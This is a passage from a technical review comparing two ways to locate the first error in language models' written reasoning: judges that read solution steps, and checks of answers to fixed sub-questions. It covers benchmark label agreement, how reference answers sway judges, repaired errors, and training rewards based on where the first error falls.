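All these scores depend on which solutions the benchmarks keep. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they sent to annotators, mostly because too few of the five experts agreed. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15%. The discarded solutions probably include many whose first error is hard to identify, so a judge would probably do worse on an unfiltered collection.

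Even among the solutions that ProcessBench kept, the first three experts often disagreed about which step was the first error. They all chose the same step in 66.7% of faulty solutions to school problems and 47.8% of faulty solutions in the hardest olympiad set. These experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult a reference solution.

### Does knowing the final answer help?

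Researchers often give a judge the correct final answer along with the solution. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps the judge check the reasoning, using their 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Eight models, from older open models to Claude Fable 5, judged the solutions first without the correct answer, then with it and a warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

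The table shows what the judges did with the 107 faulty solutions, averaged over all eight.

| Verdict | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named the exact first error | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Named an earlier step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Named a later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Missed the error | 38.3% | 16.5% |

When the judges were given the answer, they missed far fewer errors, but many of their new flags marked a step after the first error. This may be because they worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

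The benefit of the reference also depended on whether the final answer was correct. Among faulty solutions with a wrong final answer, the reference raised the share that judges flagged by 29.9 percentage points. Among the 24 faulty solutions with a correct final answer, the share fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). This is no evidence that the reference helped in those cases, and the sample is too small to show firmly that it hurt.

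A program that flagged a solution whenever its final answer differed from the reference answer, without checking the reasoning, would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed, would be 88.8%. The judges averaged 63.7% without that answer and 79.6% with it. A high detection score can therefore come from comparing answers, which is why Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing judges without the reference.

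The judges' verdicts followed the reference answer they were given. When seven of them received a faulty solution's own wrong answer as the reference, the share of these solutions they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they received the true answer.

The judges differed widely. Without the reference answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of faulty solutions and passed 96.1% of clean ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly every solution, so it caught 97.2% of faulty ones but passed only 7.8% of clean ones. The 26.1% average for locating the error exactly covers all the judges, so it doesn't show how well the best one does.

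Most of the 24 silent errors did not undermine the conclusion. Eight were in an approach that the model later dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. Two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the model had to count the values of a certain kind below 14 and wrongly reasoned that they come in identical pairs. Two values it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

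The labels are uncertain. In a pilot study, six annotators independently marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact first wrong step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if adjacent steps counted as a match. The largest source of disagreement was reasoning in which the model tries out an idea, and the researchers wrote a rule for such cases before the main study.

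This uncertainty lowers the judges' scores. For 19 solutions, the physicists and the debating AI models both chose the step given in the final label. On those, the judges named the exact first error 38.2% of the time without the reference answer and 63.2% of the time with it. Counting adjacent steps as correct gave the judges almost no advantage once Yeadon and colleagues allowed for lucky guesses, so most of the near misses were no better than chance.

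## Which approach locates errors better, and for what?

None of the studies cited here tested both sub-questions and step-level error detection on the same solutions, so we can't tell from their scores which approach is more accurate. Imani and colleagues did not check the FFS against human labels, while ProcessBench and later benchmarks score only judges that read written solutions. Wang and colleagues compared four methods on the same human-labelled solutions, but all four read the written steps. We can still compare what the two approaches examine, what they need and how they fail.

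| | Sub-questions | Step-level error detection |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker examines | Answers to set questions | The steps of the model's own solution |
| What must exist beforehand | Sub-questions, a dependency graph and a reference answer for each sub-question | A written solution and a judge |
| What counts as a location | The first sub-question with a wrong answer | The first step with an error |
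| Typical false alarm | A correct answer that differs from a wrong or ambiguous reference | A correct step that the judge rejects |
| Typical miss | A wrong reason behind a right value | A plausible step whose error shows only later |
| Model calls | One or more per run, with several runs if the reference is a majority answer | One per solution, or several per step |
| Expert time | Once per problem | Once per solution, if people do the labelling |

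### The case for sub-questions

With sub-questions, a program can compare two values, such as 24 and 20, without deciding whether a sentence is true. A wrong reference answer misleads both approaches, but a person can look at the two values and work out which is right, while a judge with a wrong reference may find fault with sound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models error-free physics solutions along with a wrong final answer presented as correct. The models flagged 58 percentage points more of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the solution rather than its conclusion.

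Fixed sub-questions also make runs comparable. Twenty runs give twenty answers to "What do the notebooks cost?", so a checker can calculate the failure rate for that question. In twenty free-form solutions, the notebook cost might appear in step 2 of one, in step 4 of another and inside a longer sum in a third, so someone would have to match up the steps first. Substitution tests are also simpler with fixed sub-questions, because the checker knows which value to replace and which later answers depend on it.

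Experts write the reference answers once per problem, however many runs follow, and this takes about two hours at CFE-Bench's rate. Labelling 20 written solutions by hand would take about ten hours at LSR-Ben's rate, with three annotators for each solution, and 50 hours at Hard2Verify's. These figures are only a rough guide because the material differs. A model judge removes most of the hand labelling, but its developers still need some human labels to check how often it is right.

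The number of model calls depends more on the design than on the approach. Eight runs of a problem with five sub-questions take eight calls if the model answers everything in one response, and 48 if it answers every question separately. A judge can read a whole solution in one call, and extra calls don't always help. When Yeadon and colleagues showed judges one step at a time and hid the later steps, the judges correctly identified the first error in 19.6% of faulty solutions, compared with 26.1% when they read the whole solution.

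### The case for reading the solution

Step-level error detection examines the solution the model wrote, whatever method the model used. It doesn't change the task, whereas splitting the problem into sub-questions can. It also needs no preparation, so a judge can check an answer to a new question.

Reading also works for arguments without intermediate values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had to leave proofs and open-ended problems out of *SCOPE-RL*, a method for training models with sub-questions, because a program could not check the answers. They also excluded sub-questions that require an explanation or a true-or-false answer. Their filter removed only 16 of 2,400 problems from one mathematics collection and 149 of 2,400 from another, but it would probably remove most of Hard2Verify, which consists largely of open-ended problems.

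Even when a problem has intermediate values, a solution can contain the right value for the wrong reason. One question in Yeadon and colleagues' study was about what happens to a violin's sound when a player puts a mute on the bridge, including whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. One solution had the correct answer, "down", but justified it by a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. A sub-question about the direction alone would have missed this error.

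### One misreading, two locations

Suppose a model writes this solution to the shopping problem, in which the 10% discount applies to the total:

| Step | Written solution | Careful judge | Comparison of sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens cost 36 dollars. | Right | Q1 right |
| 2 | The notebooks cost 20 dollars. | Right | Q2 right |
| 3 | The discount applies only to the pens. | **First error** | No sub-question |
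| 4 | The total before the discount is 56 dollars. | Right | Q3 right |
| 5 | The discount is 3.60 dollars. | Inherited error | **Q4 wrong** (reference 5.60) |
| 6 | The customer pays 52.40 dollars. | Inherited error | Final answer wrong (reference 50.40) |

The model misreads the offer in step 3 but first writes a wrong value in step 5. A careful judge would mark step 3 as the first error, but the comparison places it at Q4, the discount. The dependency graph makes Q4 look like an original error because its only input, the total of 56, is right. A substitution test would also point to Q4, since replacing 3.60 with 5.60 fixes the final answer. Neither check would reveal that the model had misread the offer.

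Adding the sub-question "Which items does the discount cover?" would move the identified first error back to the misreading, but it might also draw the model's attention to the words it had overlooked.

A judge can also flag an error too late. Step 4 doesn't conflict with step 3, and step 5 follows from step 4, so a judge that doesn't return to the problem may flag only step 5 or nothing. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that tells a model its answer is wrong and asks for the step where the error originated, not the one where it became visible. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which warns that a misreading can look fine for several steps.

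### Does a repaired error count?

Reasoning models often try an idea, notice a problem and go back, sometimes many times in one solution. To study what happens to errors in such solutions, *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,260 solutions into sentences or parts of sentences and linked each one to the earlier ones it used. In mathematics and science solutions from three reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong final answer and 6.0% to a right one.

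The estimated share of unused errors may be too high. Language models judged the steps and drew the links, and a missing link can make an error look unused. When Lee and colleagues compared the automatic links with their own on a small set of solutions, the best model scored only 0.646 out of 1.

A correction doesn't prove that the original statement was wrong. When a model explicitly corrected itself, 64% of the original statements were already right, compared with 84% of the replacements.

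In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that early errors do lasting harm. They collected 64 solutions to each of 60 competition problems and cut each solution at the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. The model had to answer from this opening alone. When that answer was wrong, the full solutions were 40% less accurate on average.

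This is a correlation, and hard problems probably produce both more bad openings and more wrong final answers. Liao and colleagues found a drop at every level of difficulty, but they used only three broad levels. Their definition of a wrong opening is also loose, because it includes any opening from which the model can't yet get the right answer, even if everything in it is true.

In a more direct test of the effect, they took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and gave the rest to the model as its own first step. In one version they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it remained in the working. This change lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%. But the altered text was nearly a complete solution, so little in it would prompt the models to start again.

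Ordinary bad openings did less harm. Liao and colleagues built a test of 53 problems, each with a faulty opening that a model had written. Most of the eight open models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with the opening than without it, or about two to six problems. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did equally well either way. These openings were harder to recover from than most, because the researchers kept only those from which neither of two DeepSeek models reached the right answer.

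The two studies are compatible because they count different things. Lee and colleagues count single statements, many of which belong to attempts the model later abandons. Liao and colleagues count the whole first attempt, which averaged 1,355 tokens in their test, as the "first step". A miscalculation in an abandoned attempt usually does no harm, but a mistaken approach at the start can affect everything after it.

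Researchers disagree about whether to count an error that the model later corrects. Yeadon and colleagues label the earliest false claim even if a later step fixes it. The instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also require a judge to mark a flawed step wrong even if later reasoning corrects it. The judge that evaluates SCOPE-RL's trained models counts a mistake only if the solution does not explicitly correct it.

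Yang and colleagues label a faulty step as wrong and the step that repairs it as right, so right and wrong steps can alternate. They tested existing process reward models on solutions with right final answers. Math-Shepherd accepted 79% of the solutions without errors but only 27% of those with repaired errors. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the figures were 98% and 88%. Yang and colleagues count rejecting a solution with repaired errors as a mistake, but under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, a judge should flag such a solution.

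Splitting a problem into sub-questions mostly hides from the checker any errors the model has already corrected. If the model first writes 24 for the notebooks, then recounts and answers 20, the checker gets only the 20.

Whether to count an error that the model later repaired depends on the purpose. Someone trying to explain a wrong answer can ignore a fully repaired error, because the answer no longer depends on it. The error should count if the goal is to judge the written reasoning, partly because repairs make a solution harder to follow. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, and four said they could not trace premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or included self-corrections. A judge can serve both purposes by reporting the faulty step along with any step that repairs it.

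### Combining the two approaches

One way to combine the approaches is to let the model solve the problem freely and extract the sub-answers afterwards. A second model reads the solution and records the solution's answer to each sub-question, and a program compares these with the reference answers. If the solution gives two values for the same quantity, the second model can record the one that later steps use. Gull and colleagues did something similar in EngTrace, searching responses for known intermediate values.

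This keeps the solver's own method, but a correct solution may never state a value the checker looks for, so the checker should record "not stated" separately from "wrong".

Another combination is to solve each step again and compare the results. *SelfCheck* (2023) does this in four stages. For a step that prices the notebooks at 24 dollars, they would work like this:

1. The model identifies the step's target, which is the cost of the notebooks.
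2. It collects the information the step needs: five notebooks at 4 dollars each.
3. It works out the target again from this information alone and gets 20.
4. It compares 20 with 24 and finds a mismatch, which is evidence of an error.

In *SelfCheck*, the target of a step is effectively a sub-question that the model writes after seeing the solution. The researchers chose to regenerate steps because training data contains less checking than solving, and because a fresh attempt may avoid the original mistake. It may still repeat the mistake if the failure is systematic. *SelfCheck* judges each step given the earlier ones, so it would accept 36 + 24 = 60 even if one of the numbers being added was wrong. This helps to separate original errors from inherited ones.

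PRO, a newer method that also rewrites steps, was designed by Wang and colleagues for errors that become visible late. It first checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it supports the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO divides that part of the solution more finely and checks it again. It then lists up to five steps where the error might have started, rewrites each one and tests whether the rewritten step fits the surrounding steps. A model uses these results to choose the most likely origin.

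In the discount example, the first two checks might miss the misreading because step 4 is compatible with step 3. PRO would probably have to find it by rewriting step 3. The final choice among candidates also mattered most when Wang and colleagues tested PRO's parts. Without it, PRO located 44.9% of first errors, down from 68.1%.

The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-72B, on 400 solutions to school problems from ProcessBench.

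| Method | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole solution | 93.3% | 65.7% |
| Each step with its premises only | 75.1% | 68.6% |
| Each part with the earlier parts | 97.4% | 71.0% |
| PRO | 90.7% | 76.8% |

PRO located the most errors but raised more false alarms than checking each part against the earlier ones. It therefore led by only about one point on ProcessBench's combined score (83.2 against 82.1), and the two methods were practically equal with the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. PRO's advantage was clearer on long chains of additions. With another model, it scored higher than the simpler method on the longest chains (56.5% against 46.6%) but slightly lower on the shortest (98.4% against 99.4%).

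PRO also takes more computation. A ten-step solution can need 19 checks before any rewriting begins. PRO rewrites steps but does not run a substitution test, because it checks whether a rewritten step fits locally without solving the rest of the problem again.

### How training uses the location

Many reasoning models learn by trying a problem several times and receiving a reward for each correct final answer. Training then makes the more successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

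SCOPE-RL uses sub-questions to get around this. If fewer than half of a model's eight attempts succeed, it tries the problem again with sub-questions, whose reference answers it can't see. The reward depends on the first wrong sub-answer:

reward = 0.5 × L/m + 0.5 × F.

Here m is the number of sub-questions, and L is the number answered correctly before the first wrong one. F is 1 if every sub-answer and the final answer are right, and 0 otherwise. With four sub-questions, the rewards are:

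| First wrong answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Second sub-question | 0.125 |
| Fourth sub-question | 0.375 |
| Final answer | 0.5 |
| None | 1 |

Liu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones by training Qwen3-8B and testing it on four sets of mathematics and science problems, without sub-questions.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only, whole problem | 55.8% |
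| Final answer only, with sub-questions | 57.6% |
| Every right sub-answer | 60.2% |
| Right sub-answers before the first wrong one | 65.9% |

Sub-questions alone helped little, so most of the gain came from the rewards. Stopping the rewards at the first wrong sub-answer added 5.7 points compared with rewarding every correct one. Liu and colleagues explain that this rule gives no credit for later answers that the model could guess without solving the earlier parts.

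The same rule also penalizes correct runs when a reference answer is wrong. If the reference for the second of four sub-questions is wrong, a fully correct run scores 0.125 instead of 1. A language model writes the references, and two people inspected 200 of the splits, but only to check whether the sub-questions depended on each other.

SCOPE-RL's second stage applies only to written solutions with a correct final answer. A judge labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, needlessly reversed or wrong, and the reward falls as the share of wrong steps rises. This stage raised average accuracy only slightly, from 65.9% to 66.4%, but shortened the solutions by about 16%. The method uses sub-questions for problems the model often fails, and step-level judging to improve solutions that already reach the right answer.

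Process reward models, which learn from step labels, can choose among finished solutions. Yang and colleagues trained one on labels that continue past the first error. It chose one of 64 solutions to each problem in a mathematics test, and 81.6% of its choices were right, compared with 77.8% for the best existing model they tried. Such models can also stop weak attempts early. Liao and colleagues used one to score the beginnings of 64 solutions per problem and continued only the highest-scoring 16. A majority vote among these 16 was about as accurate as one among all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens.

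### Which to use

Sub-questions suit developers who test a model repeatedly on the same problems and can check the intermediate values. Sub-questions let them measure failure rates and run substitution tests, which justifies the work of preparing references.

Step-level error detection is better for proofs, explanations and solutions that already exist. It is also better for checking the reasoning behind right answers, where an error may not show up in the values. In that case, the judge should first read the solution without the reference answer, so that a matching result doesn't sway its verdict.

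A developer can use both approaches to explain one important failure. The sub-answers show where the first wrong value appears, and a judge can then read the solution up to that point. The judge should start from the beginning, not from the last correct sub-answer, because the error may come earlier. In the discount example, the misreading in step 3 comes before the correct total in step 4.
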